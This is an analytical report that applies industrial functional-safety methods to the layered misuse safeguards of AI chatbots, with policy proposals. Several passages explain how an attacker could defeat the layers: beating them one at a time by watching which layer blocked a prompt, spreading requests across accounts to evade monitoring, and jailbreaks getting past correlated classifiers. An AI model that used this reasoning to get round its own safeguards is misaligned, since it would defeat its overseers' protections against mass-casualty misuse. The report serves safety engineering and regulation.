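Suppose that three layers each fail one time in ten. If they are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, which is at the strict end of the SIL 2 band for rare demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor. The shared cause has a probability of 0.01, and each layer fails for its own reasons with a probability of about 0.09:

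0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.011

The result is now in the SIL 1 band, and the shared cause accounts for more than 90% of it. A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the result only to about 0.0101, and adding more such layers could never bring it below 0.01. Even if only one failure in 100 were shared, the result for three layers would be about 0.002, twice the figure for independent layers.

IEC 61508 has a more cautious rule for design faults, based on systematic capability (SC), which grades how rigorously an element was developed. Engineers may treat a combination of two sufficiently independent SC N elements as having SC N + 1. Reeve (2014) explains in *Systematic Capability for Elements* that the gain is at most one level, however many elements they combine, so three SC 2 elements make only SC 3. The chipmaker Microchip adds that engineers may use an element in this way only once, so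 they cannot combine SC 1 elements into two SC 2 pairs and then combine the pairs to claim SC 3.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of three layers that each fail with probability 0.1 gives 0.001, an improvement of two tenfold steps, while the N + 1 rule allows only one. Engineers must also support the claim that the layers are independent with a common-cause analysis, whose thoroughness depends on the required SIL. If a regulator applied the N + 1 rule to misuse safeguards, a developer with five level 1 safeguards could claim level 2 at best.

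### What a model's safeguards have in common

AI companies typically layer several safeguards instead of relying on one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). Fable 5 launched with refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, and later analysis of usage to find patterns of misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions with Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so these details may have changed.

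Microchip lists four ways to make hardware elements sufficiently independent: using different approaches, using different technologies, avoiding shared parts and services, and avoiding shared operating, maintenance and test procedures. The usual safeguards on a language model overlap a good deal by these criteria. Some of the overlaps below are inferences, and not every product has all of them.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it may share with other layers |
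|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | As the model answers | The network that refuses is the one that could comply |
| Input classifier | Before the answer | The same underlying model, or the same written rules as the output classifier |
| Output classifier | As the model writes | The same rules, training data and testers as the input classifier |
| Account monitoring | Minutes to weeks later | The classifiers' flags, which tell staff where to look |
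| Access controls | Before any request | Little, though monitoring depends on them |

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a classifier can be another copy of the model it protects. A phrasing that confuses one copy may well confuse the other. Shared training data can also make safeguards fail together. Anthropic generated training data for Fable 5's biology classifier from a written "constitution", as it had for its earlier Constitutional Classifiers. If developers train both an input and an output classifier from the same constitution, both may miss a topic that it leaves out.

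Monitoring can depend on the classifiers, just as an operator can depend on the control system's sensor. If staff investigate only accounts that the classifiers have flagged, a jailbreak that triggers no classifier also escapes monitoring. The Forum warns that attackers can evade some classifiers by spreading a request across accounts. This would also hide the pattern from anyone who reviews accounts one by one.

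Access controls are probably the most independent layer, because rewording a prompt does not get anyone through an identity check. The Forum suggests that models with stronger refusal training might need fewer access restrictions. That could mean relying less on access controls and more on refusal training, which is one of the least independent layers.

Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 looks like a common-cause failure, because the same request, "fix this code", got past both the model's refusal training and its classifiers. But Anthropic says the answers involved only routine defensive work, so we can learn little from the case about how the layers would handle a plainly dangerous request.

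Attackers can also learn from the layers' responses. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so users can tell a classifier's block from a refusal by the model. Suppose again that three independent layers each let through one attempt in ten. An attacker who tries prompts blindly needs about 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can see which layer stopped each prompt might need only about ten attempts per layer, which add up to 30 instead of multiplying to 1,000, provided that the methods that beat each layer still work when combined.

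### Measurements of joint failure

Neural networks tend to make the same mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, trained several networks to read handwritten digits. Two versions of one design misread 0.42% and 0.49% of the test images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.002% of images, but they gave the same wrong digit on 0.21%, about 100 times as often. A network of a different design gave the same wrong digit as the first network on nearly as many images (0.19%). All these networks learned from the same 60,000 images.

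Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found much the same with language models that check the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. Independent judges would both have missed about 1.1%, but these two both missed 5.2%. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

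n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' miss rates)

For the two judges, n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3. The second judge still halved the number of misses, but multiplying the miss rates would have implied a tenfold reduction.

A judge combined with a set of 174 text-matching rules did much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of dangerous actions and the pair missed 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if the two fail independently. This supports Microchip's advice to use different technologies. But the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in cases from areas they were not written for, and they would presumably also struggle to catch a disguised request for weapons instructions. Yang did not test attackers who adapt, and warns that near-independence on these cases does not protect against someone who looks for actions that every layer misses.

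Improving one layer may not improve the whole system. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell by 20%, but the layer caught no more of the actions that a panel of three judges had missed. A developer could accurately report the lower miss rate without showing that the system had improved.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks, separately and together, on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. They used attack software set up with knowledge of which defence it faced. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests. A guard model trained to recognise harmful text reduced this to 3% on its own, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. All seven together let through 2%, too close to 3% to show that the extra six had helped.

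They then removed the guard model. When they attacked the remaining six safeguards separately, 47% of requests got past every one of them. When they attacked the six as one system, 57% got through. The best of the six let through 65% by itself, so combining them helped, but less than expected from the separate tests. The full set of seven also refused 83% of harmless test prompts.

Much of the association between these layers seems to have come from the requests, because some harmful answers are easier than others to get out of a model, whatever safeguards surround it. These differences in difficulty explained 71% of the association between the six weaker safeguards on Vicuna, but only 34% on a model with stronger safety training. If part of the shared cause lies in the main model, replacing one classifier with a more unusual one won't remove that part.

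The results also depended on the attack method. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second method, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, and the guard model let through 19% instead of 3%, even though the second method used a thirtieth of the search budget. A beta factor measured against one kind of attack may therefore be wrong for another kind.

No developer appears to have published a measured correlation between the failures of a leading commercial model's safeguards, so the claim that they fail independently is untested, at least in public. Anthropic's weaker claim about Fable 5 doesn't depend on independence, since layers can make misuse much harder without it. But a regulator could not multiply the layers' failure rates to get a combined rate without evidence that they fail independently.

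Developers can avoid assuming that layers fail independently by testing the assembled system, and the Forum recommends testing safeguards both individually and in combination. However, testing the whole system takes far more attempts. By the zero-failure formula, it takes 29 clean tests to show that one layer fails less than one time in ten, so three layers need 87. Showing directly that the whole system fails less than one time in 1,000 takes 2,995. Multiplying the three layers' failure rates instead would save about 2,900 tests, but the developer can't justify doing so without evidence that the layers fail independently.

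### Misuse found after the answer

A layer must also act in time. IEC 61508 defines the process safety time as the interval between a hazardous failure and the moment the process becomes dangerous. In Microchip's example, an electronic fuse has to disconnect its load within 10 milliseconds. A fuse that always took 20 milliseconds would deserve no credit, however reliable it was. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026) includes response time among the items engineers must specify for a protective system.

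For a chatbot, the time available to prevent harm depends on which harm the safety function should prevent. If the harm is that a user obtains nerve agent instructions, the safety function must act before the text appears on the screen. Refusal training and classifiers can do this, but a review of the account the next day is too late. If the harm is an attack with the nerve agent, there may be weeks or months for monitoring to detect the threat. If the harm is an attack with working exploit code, there may be only minutes.

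The draft of IEC 61511 makes a similar distinction between layers that prevent an event and layers that only make it less severe, such as fume alarms and evacuation procedures. Once the model has given its answer, account monitoring is a layer of the second kind. Suspending the account does not take the instructions back, so to do anything about the attack, the company has to identify the user and the police have to act. The Forum lists escalation to law enforcement as a possible response in severe cases, but it also describes human review as slow and difficult to scale.

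In Yang's study, one judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human instead of blocking them. Counting these referrals as misses rather than catches reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right way to count them depends on whether a person is there to stop the action in time, and Yang had no data on that.

Monitoring can still prevent an answer if the attacker needs many attempts. On Gray Swan's figures, 50 independent attempts to get chemical weapons help from GPT-6.2 Astra have about a 51% chance of at least one success. If the company suspended the account after ten attempts, the chance would fall to about 13%. A nightly review would be too late to stop someone who made all 50 attempts in an afternoon. An attacker with five accounts could still make 50 attempts and have the same 51% chance, so the benefit of suspension depends on how hard it is to open another account.

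Engineers handle this kind of dependence with conditional probabilities. Lundteigen gives the example of firefighters who have a 90% chance of putting out a fire if the detection system works, but only 50% if it fails. Account monitoring likewise needs at least two figures, one for a service that verifies its users' identities and a much worse one for a service that lets anyone open a new account in a minute.

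## Whether graded targets could replace a demand for zero

Even if engineers knew exactly how often each layer of protection failed, someone would still have to decide what failure rate is acceptable. In the process industries, an authority decides this before engineers choose equipment, whereas AI companies have mostly decided it for themselves. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately make this decision. The first of the ten gaps it lists in the UK's safety arrangements is the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds.

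Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, a developer has done enough to make risk acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test sets no fixed limit on risk, so a very useful model could carry more risk than a less useful one. The test also doesn't give engineers a tolerable frequency for any particular harm.

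The bill defines a harm that could serve as a starting point, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. Anthropic's proposed law has a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

### A worked scheme

Suppose a developer wants to offer a capable chatbot to anonymous users. The safety function is to withhold complete, usable instructions for making and releasing a nerve agent, and the harm it should prevent is an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The numbers that follow are invented, and the levels are not SILs.

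The authority decides to tolerate one such attack in 1,000 years from all chatbots together. Ten services could give the same help, and a group that fails with one can try the next, so each service is allowed a tenth of that rate, or 0.0001 attacks a year.

The developer then has to estimate attempts. Counting individual prompts would mix curious teenagers with murderers, so the scheme counts campaigns. A campaign is a sustained effort by a group that would go through with the attack if it got the instructions. Say that one group every five years tries this on the chatbot (0.2 a year), and that the instructions would turn one failed plot in ten into a successful attack. The share of campaigns that may get past the safeguards is

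0.0001 / (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.005

or one in 200. This falls in Level 2 of the scheme:

| Level | Campaigns that may succeed | Practices added at this level | Retest after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 | Refusal training; tests before release | 81 days |
| 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 | Separate classifiers; account monitoring; outside experts who may invent attacks | 38 days |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Vetted users only | 3 days |
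| 4 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Dangerous material filtered out of the training data | 8 hours |

The practices follow the five kinds of safeguard in GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*: data filtering, training after the main training run, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release. The retest dates assume somebody posts one new working jailbreak a year on average. They keep the chance that a certificate is still true above 80% at Level 1, 90% at Level 2, 99% at Level 3 and 99.9% at Level 4. Nobody could repeat a full expert test every eight hours, as Level 4 requires, so in practice a Level 4 service would need constant automated testing, or the developer would not release it.

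The class of attacker depends on the harm, not on the level. A nerve agent attack takes a group with some money and skill, roughly the attacker class for SL 3 in IEC 62443, so the testers must be at least that capable. We assume such a group would spend 100 hours of expert work on the chatbot over a month.

The developer hires experts, who attack the finished system for 3,000 hours without getting the complete instructions. If every hour has the same small chance of success, this supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that the average effort to a breach is at least 1,000 hours. A group that spends 100 hours then succeeds with a probability of at most

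1 − e^(−100/1,000) ≈ 0.095

On this evidence the chatbot barely reaches Level 1. But the group could also use a jailbreak that someone else has posted. If people post one working jailbreak a year on average, the chance that at least one appears during the group's month is 1 − e^(−1/12), or about 8%. The developer might block it within a day, but a patient group would be watching for it. Together, the two routes give the group up to a 17% chance of success, which is too high even for Level 1.

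More testing would help only with the group's own search for jailbreaks, not with jailbreaks it copies. To show that the search route alone stays below 0.005, experts would have to attack for about 60,000 hours without success, a year's work for 30 people.

The developer does better by changing who can use the model. A vetted service would meet the required overall figure of 0.005 if its checks turned away just over 97% of such groups, since the remaining 3% would have a 17% chance each. Anonymous users could have a version that never learned the dangerous chemistry.

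A zero-tolerance rule would also have kept the original chatbot away from anonymous users. But it would have blocked the vetted service too, since nobody can show that the service has no jailbreaks. With the graded target, chemists who pass the checks get the full model, and the authority accepts a small, stated risk in return.

### Changing the estimates

Nobody has a good count of the groups that want to make nerve agents and would ask a chatbot for help, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The table below shows how much such an error matters. It assumes that if an attack would have ten times as many victims, the authority tolerates it a tenth as often.

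| Change | Campaigns a year | Tolerable attacks a year | Campaigns that may succeed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 2 |
| Ten times as many campaigns | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 3 |
| A tenth as many campaigns | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Ten times the harm | 0.2 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 3 |
| Ten times as many campaigns and ten times the harm | 2 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 4 |

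The levels are a factor of ten apart, so each tenfold change in an estimate moves the chatbot by one level. If two analysts disagreed only about the number of campaigns, one could put the chatbot at Level 1, where anyone may use it anonymously, and the other at Level 3, where only vetted people may use it.

The authority could write the target as a frequency, as IEC 61508 does for functions in constant use. The chatbot could then give the instructions to at most one such group every 1,000 years. This limit wouldn't depend on the estimated number of campaigns, but the developer would still need that estimate to show that the chatbot met it.

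Plant engineers also work with uncertain estimates, but they have decades of records of how often vessels over-pressurise. A chatbot will also attract more campaigns against it if it gets a reputation for good chemistry or weak safeguards. The developer should therefore update the estimate at each retest, and the authority should probably start from the pessimistic end of the range.

### The cost in refused requests

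A chatbot could meet Level 4 by refusing every question about chemistry. Any scheme of graded targets therefore needs a limit on false refusals as well as on misuse, and the strictness of one limit affects how strict the other can be.

Suppose a classifier gives each chemistry request a score for how suspicious it looks. The scores of harmless requests follow a normal curve, and those of prohibited requests follow the same curve moved up by four standard deviations. The developer picks a cut-off and blocks everything above it:

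| Prohibited requests that get through | Harmless chemistry requests blocked |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 39% |

Cutting the share of prohibited requests that get through from 10% to 1% means blocking an additional one in 23 or so harmless requests from toxicologists and students. Cutting it to 0.1% means blocking roughly another one in seven. If people send 100,000 harmless chemistry questions and 1,000 prohibited ones a day, the cut-off that lets 1% of the prohibited ones through blocks about 4,700 harmless requests and 990 prohibited ones, so more than four-fifths of the blocked requests are harmless.

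To reach a stricter level, a developer can move the cut-off or build a better classifier. Moving the cut-off costs the developer less but blocks more of users' harmless requests. With a classifier that separated the two curves by five standard deviations instead of four, letting through only 0.1% of harmful requests would block 2.8% of harmless ones instead of 18%. The later version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers refused far less ordinary traffic than the prototype, although it also covered fewer topics. Setting a limit on false refusals along with the level would push developers towards better classifiers.

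The ceiling should differ between functions. Almost nobody has a legitimate need for a complete nerve agent synthesis, so a wide margin around that request does little damage. A wide margin around requests to find flaws in software would do more, because defenders make those requests all day, as the dispute over Fable 5 in June showed. The balancing test in the *FRONTIER Act* partly accounts for this, since a model that refuses much legitimate work has smaller benefits to set against its risk. But a developer could meet that test with one very beneficial use even if the model refused everyone in some smaller profession.

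### Models that anyone can download

The scheme so far assumes that the group needs this chatbot or one of its nine rivals. If a model that anyone can download gives the same help and has no working safeguards, the expected number of attacks is

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year

or one in 50 years, which is 20 times what the authority said it would tolerate. Raising the hosted chatbots to Level 4 would hardly change this figure.

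A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer patch or monitor the copies, and its test results are a poor guide to the versions that other people alter and pass on. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite work in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

In the worked scheme, a developer who publishes a model's weights should get no credit for refusal training, classifiers, monitoring or vetting. Only filtering the training data would count, and only if testers could not restore the missing knowledge by training the model further. A model capable enough to need even Level 1 would normally have to stay on the developer's servers.

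Toh and Jain reach a similar conclusion. They sort AI systems into three tiers of access by capability, autonomy, field of use, and declared purpose and safety record. The highest tier indicated by any of these factors applies, so a developer can't lower a powerful model's tier by calling it educational. This rule also avoids the arithmetic on rankings that Braband criticised. They would not allow models in the top tier to be downloaded. But they accept that open weights have benefits, including private use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few suppliers, and would keep weights open in the lowest tier and part of the middle one.

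A national regulator can enforce this only on developers within its jurisdiction. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, and that Chinese developers increasingly publish weights, which are hard to control once released.

Once an equally capable model is available to download, a strict level for hosted chatbots still leads to refusals of legitimate requests but adds very little safety. A company would then want to argue for a less strict target. The *FRONTIER Act* seems to have been written with a version of this argument in mind. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots.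 A developer could therefore point to a textbook but not to a rival's unguarded model. This rule is good for incentives because it stops companies from using one another as an excuse, but the downloadable model remains available.

Delaying public access to a capability by a year can still be valuable, depending on the harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI gives those who protect computer systems an advantage that may be temporary. They can use the time to find and fix flaws before strong hacking abilities become widely available. Defenders can fix much less in the case of nerve agents, because people's vulnerability to them can't be patched like software. A strict level for hosted models would therefore give defenders useful time to prepare for cyber attacks, but would mostly just delay chemical ones. The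 authority should review the level whenever a comparable model becomes downloadable.

### A safety case in place of a level

Many safety engineers would drop the single label and ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries followed after their own disasters. Instead of checking compliance with detailed rules, regulators began to set goals and let companies work out how to meet them. One reason was that detailed rules fall behind when an industry changes quickly, as rules about jailbreaks would.

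In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) make the strongest case for judging each deployment separately. They call the usual work on leading AI models "upstream" safety, because developers examine a model's capabilities apart from any particular use. Traditional engineers work "downstream", on a product in its setting. The same humanoid robot needs limits on its strength in a care home, where it touches frail people, and a dependable off switch in a factory, where it mainly endangers the maintenance staff. Car makers have a procedure for assessing a part before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor, which has far fewer possible uses than a language model. The difficulty was that one car might have a motor at each wheel and another just one on the rear axle.

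The BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) is a template for combining the two kinds of work. One part covers ethics, including what people lose when safety measures reduce privacy or fairness. Another covers the whole system around the model, including monitoring and human oversight. Two more cover the models themselves, one for single-purpose models and one for general-purpose models, including their dangerous capabilities and guardrails. For the hypothetical chatbot, the developer would write one argument about the vetted service and another about the anonymous version. McDermid and colleagues describe building blocks from earlier work that fit these two arguments quite well. The argument for the anonymous version would be that the model can't produce the instructions (inability), and the argument for the vetted service would be that other measures prevent the harm (control).

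A safety case still needs a numerical target. An early version of Google DeepMind's safety framework asked for a safety case that would keep incidents below a set level. McDermid and colleagues say that for harms this severe, any number above zero looks highly undesirable. They suggest counting an incident whenever a safeguard is triggered. Several safeguards would have to fail before anyone came to harm, so a company could allow some incidents and still keep the risk acceptable.

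Counting how often safeguards are triggered works for a plant with independent alarms, but badly for misuse. The count rises when more people try to misuse the model, even if the safeguards are excellent, and falls when a jailbreak gets past every layer without triggering any of them, which is the case that matters most. A developer could record its lowest monthly count just after somebody found a universal jailbreak.

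Habli and colleagues acknowledge that, without the right attitude, writing a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 found this problem. Critics also say that the method lacks robust evidence, and Habli and colleagues accept that industries adopt it because it looks sensible, not because anyone has proved that it works. The process tables in IEC 61508 also lack robust evidence.

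At least one leading developer has taken up the idea of safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, introduces them and requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. In the British tradition, the company writes the case and a regulator decides whether to accept it. If OpenAI both writes and accepts its own safety cases, they may improve its decisions, but nobody outside the company has agreed to the remaining risk.

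### What a label is worth

A level is much easier to use than a safety case. A hospital could require Level 2 in a contract without reading 300 pages of argument, and a court could ask whether a company had met the level it claimed. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal published in the United States in November 2026 without a named author, mainly criticizes the present system for lacking a common hazard scale. Without one, it argues, regulators have nothing to base requirements on, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts have trouble deciding who is liable.

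However, a level looks more exact than it is. A reader can't tell from "Level 2" that the estimate behind it could as easily have produced Level 1 or Level 3, whereas a safety case would state the guess of one campaign every five years, and critics could attack it. Regulators also can't say with much confidence how bad the harm would be if they can't measure what a model can do. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are no agreed methods even for evaluating what models can do with cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

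Developers would also design to the label. The easiest way to do so in the worked scheme is to split the safety function. Suppose the developer lists ten nerve agents as ten functions, and each gets the full allowance of 0.0001 attacks a year. A tenth of the campaigns concern each agent, so the share that may succeed becomes

0.0001 / (0.02 × 0.1) = 0.05

and every function drops to Level 1. The chatbot hasn't changed, but the authority has now accepted ten times as many attacks. To prevent this, the authority has to define the functions itself, or at least fix one allowance for chemical weapons as a whole.

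A level and a safety case can be used together. Engineers already put SILs inside safety cases, where the level is one claim that the argument has to support. A regulator could ask for both a published level and a safety case that gives the estimates behind it, though people would still be tempted to read only the level. The safety case would also show how the level would change if each estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

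### Where policy stands

As of early December 2026, no government or industry body appears to have set a tolerable frequency for AI misuse. These bodies disagree first about who should set it.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies together define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control, and the safeguards that each level requires. The scheme is based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal examiners would work inside the companies and check the safeguards as the AI models were built.

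These levels grade hazard, not reliability. A laboratory's biosafety level depends mainly on the pathogen and the work, and nobody has to estimate how many people will try to steal a sample. A hazard level for AI would likewise avoid the need to estimate the number of misuse attempts, which is the shakiest number in the worked scheme. But it could not show whether the prescribed safeguards were strong enough, which the worked scheme at least tries to do. The proposal also calls for the levels to be published within six months, while the Institute for Security and Technology expected the measurements and qualified assessors for the federal framework it reviewed to take several years to put in place.

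Under the *FRONTIER Act*, government-licensed private verifiers would judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and metrics, so two verifiers might reach different verdicts on the same model. The bill deals sensibly with outdated tests, because a verifier can lose its licence if its methods become obsolete. It can also lose its licence if a model it approved falls short, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer ignored its advice. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the penalty for breaking the bill's reporting rules is up to $1 million per violation per day.

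California has already signed a version of this into law. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations by 1 January 2028 to assess new frontier models. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors a year later.

Such state laws may not survive. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, but that their draft would override state AI laws. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups urged senators to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards and to leave states free to go further. The Institute for Security and Technology had warned in June that if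 Congress overrides state law before anyone has worked out how to measure the risks, there could be a period with neither working state rules nor a working federal system.

On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed a framework, ordered by President Trump on 2 June, for testing whether leading American models can carry out cyber attacks. Companies may decline to take part. The tests measure what a model can do, not how well its safeguards hold, so they could supply the first step of a graded scheme, which is estimating the size of the possible harm, but could not measure the resistance a model has achieved. Severity bands like those that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November, as Ferreira reported, could help with the same step.

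In the European Union, companies may sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based at least on the model's capabilities, and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must leave a safety margin and must not go ahead with a model whose risk they find unacceptable. This is closer to a graded target than anything in American law, but each company defines its own tiers, so the same tier may not mean the same level of risk at different companies.

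According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to form a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They know more than anyone else about how their safeguards fail, and could probably write good test methods and process requirements. They are less suited to setting the tolerable frequency, because the people at risk, such as those in the railway station, would have no vote in such a body.
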